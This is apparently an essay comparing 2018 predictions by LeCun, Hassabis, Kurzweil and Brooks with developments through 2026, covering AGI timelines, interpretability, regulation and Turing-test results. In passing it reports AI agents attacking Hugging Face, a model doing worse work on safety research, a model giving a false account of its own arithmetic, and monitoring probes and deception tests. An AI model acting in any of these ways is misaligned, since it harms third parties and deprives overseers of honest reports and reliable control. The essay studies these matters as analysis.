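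JEPA adds another difficulty, because the guardrails check predicted states that leave out detail by design. A guardrail can't detect that a person is about to get hurt if the encoder has discarded the information that would show it.

### A nearer date and the same lack of fear

LeCun had no doubt in 2018 that AGI would come, but he told Ford that it "might take 50 years, it might take 100 years" (p. 130). His most recent figure, which DoNews reported he gave on a podcast in December 2024, was at least five or six years, or about 2030 at the earliest. In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, he gave no date but said that a few conceptual breakthroughs were still necessary. That May, Capacity wrote that he thought human-level AI was not coming any time soon.

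So his timescale has probably shortened, but by less than the gap between those numbers, because "at least five or six years" is a minimum and "50 or 100" was closer to an expectation. He had also given Ford something like a minimum, since he thought machines would need about ten years to learn how the world works by watching it, and that this had to happen "way before" AGI. That put the earliest date well after 2028, perhaps only a few years later than the minimum he gave in 2024.

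LeCun also argued, in a 2025 episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*), that the hardest problem is reaching the intelligence of a dog, not that of a person. If so, the remaining steps to human-level AI might go quickly after that, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence that progress will be gradual.

LeCun's lack of fear in 2018, unlike Hinton's, did not depend much on when AGI would arrive. Of the six arguments he gave Ford, only the one about seat belts assumes that AGI is distant. The other five would apply equally well if it arrived next year, so it is consistent of him to shorten his timescale without worrying more.

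Evidence about how machines behave ought to matter more to LeCun, but he called the incidents of 2026 "totally preventable" and blamed them on bad engineering. He may be right about each of them, but almost any accident looks preventable afterwards, and he hasn't said what a well-engineered system would have to do to change his mind.

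## Demis Hassabis: the view from a company trying to build AGI

In 2018, Demis Hassabis took the danger of AGI more seriously than LeCun did, although his company, DeepMind, was trying to build it. He had co-founded DeepMind for that purpose in 2010, and sold it to Google in 2014 because Google's computing power would let him reach that goal sooner. When Ford asked about the fears of Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom, Hassabis replied, "I'm in the middle" (*Architects of Intelligence*, p. 177).

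### What he told Ford

Hassabis agreed with Bostrom that the control problem needed far more research, but he was "very confident" that people could manage the risks (p. 178). Researchers had only just built systems that did anything interesting, so hardly anyone had tried to analyze how they worked. Once researchers did, he expected them to learn how to control these systems and work out their limits mathematically. He also expected best practices to follow and many outsiders' fears to prove unfounded. He still thought some long-term problems were hard enough that work on them should begin at once.

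He was also "quite pessimistic" about a world without AI (p. 181). He thought climate change and Alzheimer's disease needed better solutions, and he didn't see where the global coordination or the resources would come from. But he had just told Ford that rules for AI would fail if some countries didn't adopt them (p. 179). Making AI safe therefore required global coordination too, and he wanted AI so badly because he didn't see that coordination happening.

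In the printed interview, Hassabis gave no date for AGI and said only that his milestones, such as transfer learning, were a long way off. He was more specific about science. He hoped AI would speed up fundamental breakthroughs within ten years, and he named protein folding as one problem DeepMind was working on (p. 175). DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins well within that time, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

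### Are the systems still black boxes?

Anyone with a neural network's file can read every connection strength in it, but reading them doesn't show why the network gave a particular answer. Hassabis predicted that most systems would stop being black boxes in this sense over the next decade, which ends in 2028 (p. 178).

Researchers have partly explained one of the black-box systems he had in mind. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Hassabis and colleagues extracted chess ideas from the internal activity of AlphaZero. They chose positions that illustrated each idea and showed them to four grandmasters, who then got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions.

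Language models are much harder to take apart. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes one of the most detailed attempts:

1. The researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate part of the model. Its building blocks are "features", patterns of activity that each tend to stand for one thing, such as Texas.
2. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the final answer.
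3. They changed some of those features in the original model, to check that the answer changed as their map predicted.

When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas on the way to answering "Austin". When they swapped in features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model reasoned in two steps.

The same study found that a model can describe its own reasoning incorrectly. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model said it had carried the one, the method taught in school. Internally, it had estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately. The researchers' method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also explains one answer at a time, so it is little help in predicting what the model will do later.

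DeepMind's own interpretability team reported disappointing results in March 2025 from using features to detect users with harmful intentions. A much simpler tool, called a linear probe, multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probe detected harmful intentions almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of request, where the detectors built from features did worse. The team cut back its work on the feature-based method. A probe could be very useful for monitoring, but it detects only what its makers thought to look for.

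OpenAI's failure to find out exactly why GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research shows how far researchers still are from understanding these models. Hassabis made a similar point about the whole field in July 2026, when he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that advances were "outpacing our understanding of the technology." His prediction has two years left, but it will almost certainly fail for the leading models unless AI itself speeds up the research enormously.

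In 2018 Hassabis expected researchers to understand the systems first and develop protocols from that understanding. He now wants the protocols straight away, with outside tests for deception and a rule of good practice that models write out their reasoning in a form people can read. The addition example shows why written reasoning is a weaker safeguard than the understanding he expected to have.

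His forecast that outsiders' fears would fade is harder to judge, because it depended on an understanding that doesn't yet exist. Since then, insiders, including Hassabis, have voiced similar fears.

### From open papers to a race

Ford asked whether China might gain an advantage in AI. Hassabis replied, "I don't think it's a race in that sense." He said researchers knew one another, collaborated and published openly (p. 179). He mentioned that the Chinese company Tencent had built a clone of AlphaGo, and seemed relaxed about it.

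That was a fair description of much AI research in 2018. Google's researchers had published the Transformer the year before, and OpenAI was free to build its GPT models on it. But in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and could hold back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. One DeepMind researcher told the newspaper they couldn't imagine the company publishing the Transformer now.

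Even AlphaFold became less open. In an account of a talk Hassabis gave at Stanford, McDowell (2026) credits him with deciding to give the system away. But DeepMind withheld the code when it described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, and released it for academic use six months later, after scientists protested.

Researchers at rival companies still know one another, partly because the companies keep hiring them from each other. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, whom Ford also interviewed, left to co-found a company that aims to automate research.

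In 2018 Hassabis cited open publication as evidence that there was no race to worry about. His July essay describes the field as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". Some of the openness he valued survives in China, where companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models. But he now sees a danger in it, and warns in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that within 18 months open models beyond any government's control could have the hacking abilities AI has today, along with far more serious biological and nuclear ones.

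### Google and weapons

Hassabis told Ford that AI should stay under meaningful human control, which meant banning the development and use of fully autonomous weapons (p. 179). He had signed an open letter on the subject and supported a pledge organized by the Future of Life Institute. Since he was making a demand rather than a forecast, the fair test is whether he and his company have stood by it.

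In June 2018, Google seemed to go further than Hassabis when it published a set of AI principles after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone programme. The principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. According to a 2024 report in *Time*, when DeepMind's founders sold the company, they had also won a promise that its technology would not be used for military purposes.

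On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list. Hassabis announced the new principles in a post he wrote with James Manyika, by then a Google executive. They cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

The change did not formally contradict what Hassabis had told Ford. Under the new principles, the company still promises appropriate human oversight and respect for international law, and it can sell software to an army without building a machine that chooses whom to kill. But outsiders can check a flat refusal more easily than a promise of "appropriate" oversight, because the company decides what is appropriate. The reason given for the change is also the one Hassabis had rejected in 2018, when he said that AI wasn't a race between countries.

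### A date that keeps getting closer

Hassabis used to put AGI five to ten years away. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, says he shortened this to three to five years early in 2026. He had already hinted at a timeline of about five years. In June 2025, Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, reported his claim that AGI would let people start colonizing the galaxy in 2030, which presumably requires AGI to exist by then.

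At Stanford in 2026, Hassabis predicted AGI in "2030 plus or minus a year", as quoted in Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*. That matches a forecast of three to five years from early 2026. His forecast changed in October, when he told *The Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*). This moves the middle of his range from 2030 to the spring of 2029. Hunt notes that it isn't clear which technical advance persuaded him.

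The sequence of estimates may be less orderly than it looks. Kanchwala points out in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that other outlets reported longer estimates from Hassabis earlier in the year. Hassabis also attaches no probability to these ranges, so they aren't 50 percent dates in Ford's sense.

They refer to an unusually demanding kind of AGI. Hassabis wants a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including original thought, and he has proposed an "Einstein test" for it. In Kanchwala's version, engineers train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. In 程's version, the cutoff is 1901 and the system must match Einstein's 1905 papers.

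Almost no human could pass either version, so a machine that could do nearly everyone's job might still fail. The test would also be hard to run fairly. Leading models learn from far more text than survives from before 1911, so a system might fail because it had too little training text. Still, unlike proving a famous conjecture, the test measures whether a system can decide which question to ask, as Einstein had to.

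### Slowing down, and who would decide

In July Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices American brokerages under government supervision. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks. Any model that reaches them counts as "frontier", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are public.
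2. Developers voluntarily hand over such models up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking, biological threats and deception.
3. Once the tests prove reliable, passing them becomes a condition of selling in the United States.
4. If the danger grows, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted it running before the end of the year. A week later, Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that support for the idea was growing.

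Under the plan, experts could change the tests every few months, which a legislature can't do. But FINRA supervises thousands of firms, while only a handful of companies build frontier models, so each would pay a large share of its own regulator's budget. Hassabis's answer is a board with an independent majority. A harder problem is that tests just before release come too late to prevent accidents during development, like the Hugging Face attack. A rule about the American market also can't stop someone from downloading a foreign model's weights.

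On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Hassabis wrote that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

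A month later in Dublin, Hassabis called that year's hacking incidents "early warning shots". The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reports his view that today's systems are too weak to do major damage, but that bigger incidents could come within a year or two. He supported an international standards body and wanted AI companies to borrow safety practices from biology and nuclear power. But InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reports that he had not signed the letter in which Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists had just asked for something similar.

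The following week he told *The Wall Street Journal* that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Kanchwala thinks this is in tension with the warning in Dublin. The two are compatible if Hassabis objects to detailed laws and not to a technical body with flexible tests. But his plan eventually makes those tests compulsory, which would require a law.

### Does he have reasons to sound confident?

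Hassabis has spent his life trying to build AGI, so he has an obvious motive to believe that people can control it, since otherwise he ought to stop. Russell suspected this sort of motive in his colleagues, and Bengio later admitted to it. Hassabis also needed Google's money and talented recruits, and doubts about the work's safety would not have helped him get either.

By 2026 his interests could explain almost anything he said. Predicting AGI soon excites investors, and calling for a slowdown suits a company that has fallen behind. Nolan reports that Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed its June launch target and was months late. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* asks in its headline whether the companies' calls amount to "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". Strategic retreat is a weak explanation in Hassabis's case, because Axios reports that he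 had spent months promoting his plan privately before he published it in July. Anthropic, which was not behind, had also asked for a slowdown.

His defenders can point out that he signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and that DeepMind pays for safety research. The research is stronger evidence in his favour, because the signature committed him to nothing. DeepMind let its interpretability team announce that a favourite method had given disappointing results, which a company that wanted only reassurance would probably not have done.

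Motives aside, his 2018 reasoning no longer supports the confidence he expressed then. He told Ford that human ingenuity would overcome the problems if enough people around the world worked on them (p. 179). He still believes this, but in his July essay he adds that it will happen only if the field gives itself time and space, and that "we aren't doing that."

It is also unclear how much he could do about it from inside Google. He told Ford that Google had agreed to an ethics board for DeepMind's technology when it bought the laboratory (p. 167). In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had turned down DeepMind's request for a more independent legal structure. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini's development and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar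 Pichai.

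## Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks: why one said 2029 and the other 2200

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AGI will arrive in 2029, while Brooks guessed 2200. Both men had followed the field for more than forty years by 2018, so differences in knowledge explain little of the 171-year gap. They disagree about how technology advances and about what a machine must do to count as human-level.

### Kurzweil counts doublings

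Kurzweil told Ford, on page 237 of *Architects of Intelligence*, that people who expected human-level AI to take a century wrongly assumed progress would be linear and suffered from "engineer's pessimism", the feeling that a problem is hopeless because you haven't solved it yet. His example was the Human Genome Project. After seven years it had collected 1 percent of the genome, and critics said the rest would take 700 years. But the total was doubling every year, and 1 percent doubled seven times is 128 percent. By Kurzweil's account, the project finished seven years later.

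Kurzweil thought computing behaved the same way. He cited a study by President Obama's science advisers, who had looked at a dozen standard engineering problems (pp. 237–238). Over ten years, hardware had improved about a thousandfold and software by even more. Multiplied together, these gains come to at least a millionfold, or one doubling every six months.

One weakness of the comparison is that a genome has a known length, so anyone could see that the project had reached 1 percent, whereas nobody knew in 2018 what fraction of AGI existed. Kurzweil had tried to fill this gap by studying the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarizes the argument in his 2005 book that brain scans were doubling in resolution every year and that working models of the brain would follow closely. By 2018 he pictured the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, as about 300 million small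 modules (pp. 230–231). Each recognizes one pattern, and together they form a hierarchy that the system builds for itself. He believed that deep learning inside the modules, with such a hierarchy above them, was enough for AGI (p. 233).

Engineers got much of the way to what Kurzweil forecast, but by a different method. A large language model is one big network, and Kurzweil said the brain does not work that way. He was right that growth in computing would matter enormously. He also expected that a machine able to follow the implications of language could learn about the world by reading (pp. 235–236), which is roughly what happened.

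### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil expected AI to become superhuman as soon as it reached human level, because computers already read much faster than people (p. 238), but he rejected a fast takeoff. He predicted that in the 2030s tiny robots in the bloodstream would connect people's brains to computers elsewhere, and that by 2045 this would multiply human intelligence a billionfold, a point he called the singularity (pp. 239–240).

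This shaped his answer on existential risk. When Ford raised the alignment problem, Kurzweil replied that people's goals don't align with each other's either, and that it was wrong to picture AI as "an alien invasion from Mars" (p. 243). He expected people to merge with AI and thought they had already begun to do so with their smartphones. He therefore believed the best way to make AI safe was to improve how people govern themselves (p. 249). He took the danger seriously, and pointed out that he had written about it long before Musk. His model for handling it was biotechnology, where scientists had agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California decades before the technology matured.

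But Kurzweil's own dates put superhuman machines in 2029 and the brain connections only in the 2030s. For some years, people would face a superhuman AI while their closest link to it was still something like a phone. He also told Ford he wasn't worried about AI acting on its own, a position that is harder to defend since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Brooks lists what is missing

Brooks ran MIT's AI laboratory for a decade and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He told Ford that if nobody had demonstrated something in a laboratory 30 years ago, it was too early to expect a practical product now (p. 426). A car drove itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, but in 2018 nobody could yet buy a self-driving car.

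Brooks accepted that some things grow exponentially, "but not everything" (p. 427). Engineers could keep shrinking transistors because a smaller one still stores the same zero or one, but they couldn't keep halving the size of a battery, which has to hold a certain amount of energy. New ideas came even less regularly. In the 1980s and 1990s researchers wrote off about a hundred approaches to AI, and one of them, the training method behind deep learning, succeeded after 30 years. Brooks said nobody could have predicted which one would. He thought AGI would need hundreds more algorithms.

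Brooks's main complaint was that people see a machine do one thing well and assume it has a general ability. When a person does something well, observers can safely guess what else that person can do, but the same guess fails for machines. Brooks called the demonstrations in polished robot videos "cooked", meaning that a team behind the scenes made them work (pp. 428–429). AlphaGo played Go superbly without knowing what a game was or that people existed (p. 436).

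Brooks pointed out that a person using a cheap plastic grabber, the toy with a handle at one end and a claw at the other, can manipulate objects better than any robot (p. 432). So robots need more than a better claw. He had recently assembled some IKEA furniture and estimated that it took 200 different dexterous tasks. He thought his company's robots might manage a rough version of one of them after months of work.

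Besides the problem of hands, Brooks said, no machine remembered its own experience, worked towards long-term goals or knew that today was a different day from yesterday. He called every AI program "an idiot savant living in a sea of now" (p. 436). He also said insects were still better than any robot at learning from a few examples and adapting to the world (p. 431).

Brooks dismissed fears of superintelligence. He thought people understood AGI about as well as Parisians understood the first hot-air balloons, when they worried that the passengers' souls would get sucked out (p. 440). He expected AGI to come gradually, into a world that had already changed, and he thought the real danger was people exploiting insecure computer systems. But if, as he said, nobody knows what AGI will look like, there are no grounds for calling it harmless.

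### How the two methods part

Neither man showed Ford a calculation that produces his date, but a small example gives the flavour of each.

If AGI needs about 2,000 times the computing power of 2018, computing power must double eleven times. That would take until 2029 at one doubling a year, or until 2040 at one every two years. If AGI needs a thousand times more than that, it would take only ten more doublings, and the dates would move to 2039 and 2060. Someone who thinks in doublings can underestimate the computing power needed by a factor of a thousand and still miss the date by only a decade or two, which helps explain Kurzweil's confidence.

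Suppose instead that AGI requires solving six problems, that each takes 30 years, and that work on each can start only after the previous one is solved. AGI would then take 180 years and arrive in 2198. More computing power would not change that date, but if six teams could work on the problems at the same time, they would finish in 2048.

The methods can also be combined. If the speed of research doubles every *D* years, then after *T* years researchers have done

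*D* × (2^(*T*/*D*) − 1) / ln 2

years of work at the 2018 pace. Setting this equal to 180 gives about 57 years if research speed doubles every twenty years, and about 38 if it doubles every ten. AGI then arrives around 2075 or 2056. So two people could agree on the whole list of problems and still differ by more than a century, depending on whether research speeds up and how many problems yield at the same time.

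Since 2018, language models have improved at conversation, programming and mathematics together, using much the same method for each. This favours Kurzweil's forecast, though the method has done little for robot hands, as Brooks's would suggest.

### The $20,000 bet

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people conversing with it by text couldn't reliably tell it from a human. Kurzweil thought a machine would need the full range of human intelligence to pass a properly organized version of this test (p. 231). An intelligent machine might still fail, just as someone who spoke only Mandarin would fail the test in English.

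In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) put $20,000 on it. Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet that no computer would pass by 2029. If he wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and otherwise to Kurzweil's foundation. The rules, which Kurzweil (2002) published in *A wager on the Turing test*, are much stricter than most versions of the test:

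1. A committee picks three human judges and three human "foils", whom the judges mustn't know.
2. Each judge chats by text for two hours with each foil and with the computer, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. Everyone is allowed to lie.
3. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
4. Each judge also ranks the four from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the foils.

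If the computer were so good that the judges ranked all four at random, it would still meet the last condition only 56 percent of the time, and a real person in its place would do no better. Each session has at least three trials, but the published rules don't make clear how many the computer has to pass.

Kurzweil has not tried to win by accepting weak claims. When promoters announced in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, he found it lacking and posted his own conversation with it, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims before a valid one.

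### Turing tests with language models

The best recent evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). In each game, an interrogator had five minutes to message a person and an AI at once, then had to pick the person. The 284 participants were students and paid online workers, and they produced 1,023 usable games.

| AI system | How often interrogators took it for the human |
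|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

The persona was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With this persona, GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the humans did. Jones and Bergen then ran 396 games of 15 minutes each with LLaMa and the newer GPT-5. They report that three systems passed at least 50 percent of the time, and the third must be GPT-5.

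Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, allowed much more time and used Finnish, which they expected to expose the machine. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions for passing as a person. After games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 of the 36 judges chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. Judges did worst when they relied on language, because many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. With only 36 games, the true odds could be about two to one in the judges' favour. The games also tested the machine less thoroughly than their length suggests, since a typical judge asked only five questions and spent part of the time answering someone else's questions.

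*Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier and far larger experiment in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with one partner. They identified bots correctly 60 percent of the time. That is better than guessing, but the test was easier for the bots because players had no human to compare them with.

None of these experiments comes close to meeting the Kapor rules. Expert judges with two hours could set traps, and Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the AI's instructions. Still, Kurzweil has three years left and the models are improving. Metaculus has had the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* open since 2020, and the 524 people who have forecast on it put his chance of winning at 85 percent.

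Kurzweil has been less reliable on other points. He told Ford that most experts now expected AGI between 2038 and 2048 (p. 236), but the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 had said 2061. In September 2026 itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still expected human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity in 2045. However, its headline gives a millionfold increase in human intelligence by 2045, while he had told Ford a billionfold.

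Kurzweil's predicted gain by 2045 shrank by a factor of a thousand, while the date stayed the same. A slower doubling rate could account for the difference. In 2018 he said computing doubled every year. expanding.mind's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, an online summary of his 2024 book, gives about 16 months, and at that rate the 27 years from 2018 to 2045 bring roughly a millionfold increase.

On ageing, Kurzweil told Ford that within about ten years diligent people would gain more life expectancy each year than they used up (p. 241). *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) reports that he thinks ageing could stop being a one-way street within about a decade. If he means the same milestone, his forecast has slipped by eight years, but if he means reversing ageing, which in 2018 he put a decade after that milestone, it is on schedule.

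### Brooks marks his own work

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and promised to grade it every year until 2050. After eight years, he concluded in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026), that he had done pretty well but had been "a little too optimistic".

| Prediction from January 2018 | Brooks's date | Position in mid-2026, by his account |
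|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Came true in 2023 with language models |
| Conversational agent with long-term context | In use by 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Robot that carries a parcel from van to hallway | In use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Demonstration no earlier than 2026 | No demonstration |
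| Robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Nothing close |
| Dexterous robot hands widely available | 2030 to 2040 | Very slow progress |
| Robot that seems as intelligent as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| Robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

Brooks's robotics predictions have held up very well. In July 2026, he felt safe enough to settle seven predictions early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. But most of his dates are "no earlier than" dates, which can't fail if the predicted event never happens. They show that he was right to resist the hype of 2018, though they are much weaker evidence on whether 2200 is a sensible guess.

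Brooks scored himself too generously on his prediction of a "next big thing" after deep learning. He admits he had no idea it would be language models, but he counts them as deep learning's successor. Yet he had agreed with Ford that deep learning meant neural networks with many layers, trained by backpropagation (p. 433), and language models fit that description. He had also guaranteed Ford that something new would be driving progress within ten years, but by his own definition, deep learning is still driving it. He may have scored himself too harshly on conversational agents. He marked himself down because language models lack lasting memory, but OpenAI had already given ChatGPT a way to draw on a user's earlier chats.

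Brooks isn't impressed by language models on their own. He says they produce something that *sounds* like an answer, and recalls ChatGPT giving him detailed instructions for using Apple software functions that didn't exist. He expects the useful work of the next decade to go into constraining the models, and says this has already brought real progress in coding assistants.

Brooks is far more scathing about humanoid robots, the two-legged machines that several companies promise to put in people's homes. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Companies show their robots dancing, he says, but a dance on a hard floor is a rehearsed routine, and a person remotely operates the robots in live demonstrations of handling objects. Two-legged robots are also unsafe to stand near because they can fall on people. Brooks has built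 humanoids since 1992, so he knows the difficulties firsthand. He also now runs a company that sells robots on wheels.

Driverless taxis show why Brooks distrusts demonstrations. Waymo's cars look fully autonomous because they carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but they sometimes need help from remote staff. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, the cars sent staff so many requests for confirmation that replies were delayed and stationary Waymos blocked junctions. Brooks was right to tell Ford that a driverless equivalent of Uber within five years was "totally unrealistic" (p. 430). Waymo's service is much more than a staged demonstration, even though it needs occasional human help.

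### What would count as being right

Kurzweil has given the clearer test. He wins his bet with Kapor if a computer passes the Turing test under their rules by the end of 2029. Even if he wins, his larger claim, that only a machine with the full range of human intelligence could pass, might be false. Jones and Bergen's results already count against it for short tests, because GPT-4.5's score doubled when they told it to act young and use slang, which can't have made it more intelligent.

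Kurzweil could win his bet on the Turing test without proving Brooks wrong. The judges communicate by text, so they can't test dexterity, which Brooks's AGI would need along with a memory of previous days and the ability to find its way around the physical world. Probably nobody alive today will see whether Brooks was right about 2200, but he also made predictions with earlier dates that can be checked much sooner. If a robot could assemble an unfamiliar piece of furniture before 2036, that would be strong evidence against him.

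Without tests like these, people can announce AGI whenever they like. In September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had arrived, or virtually arrived, with GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test.

Kurzweil's date is much easier to defend for work done at a computer than for a machine with a capable body. But even if AGI needs a body, 2200 depends on research continuing at its historical pace. Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) describes that pace, estimating that a new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration and that most software takes at least twenty more to spread. ChatGPT, however, had hundreds of millions of users within three years of its release. Brooks could fairly reply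 that businesses take much longer to reorganize around a tool than people take to try it.

A reader commenting on the post asked whether generative AI was shortening these cycles. Brooks answered that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made about every technology on his list. His examples are good evidence about research done by people, but none of them involved a technology that could do the research itself.
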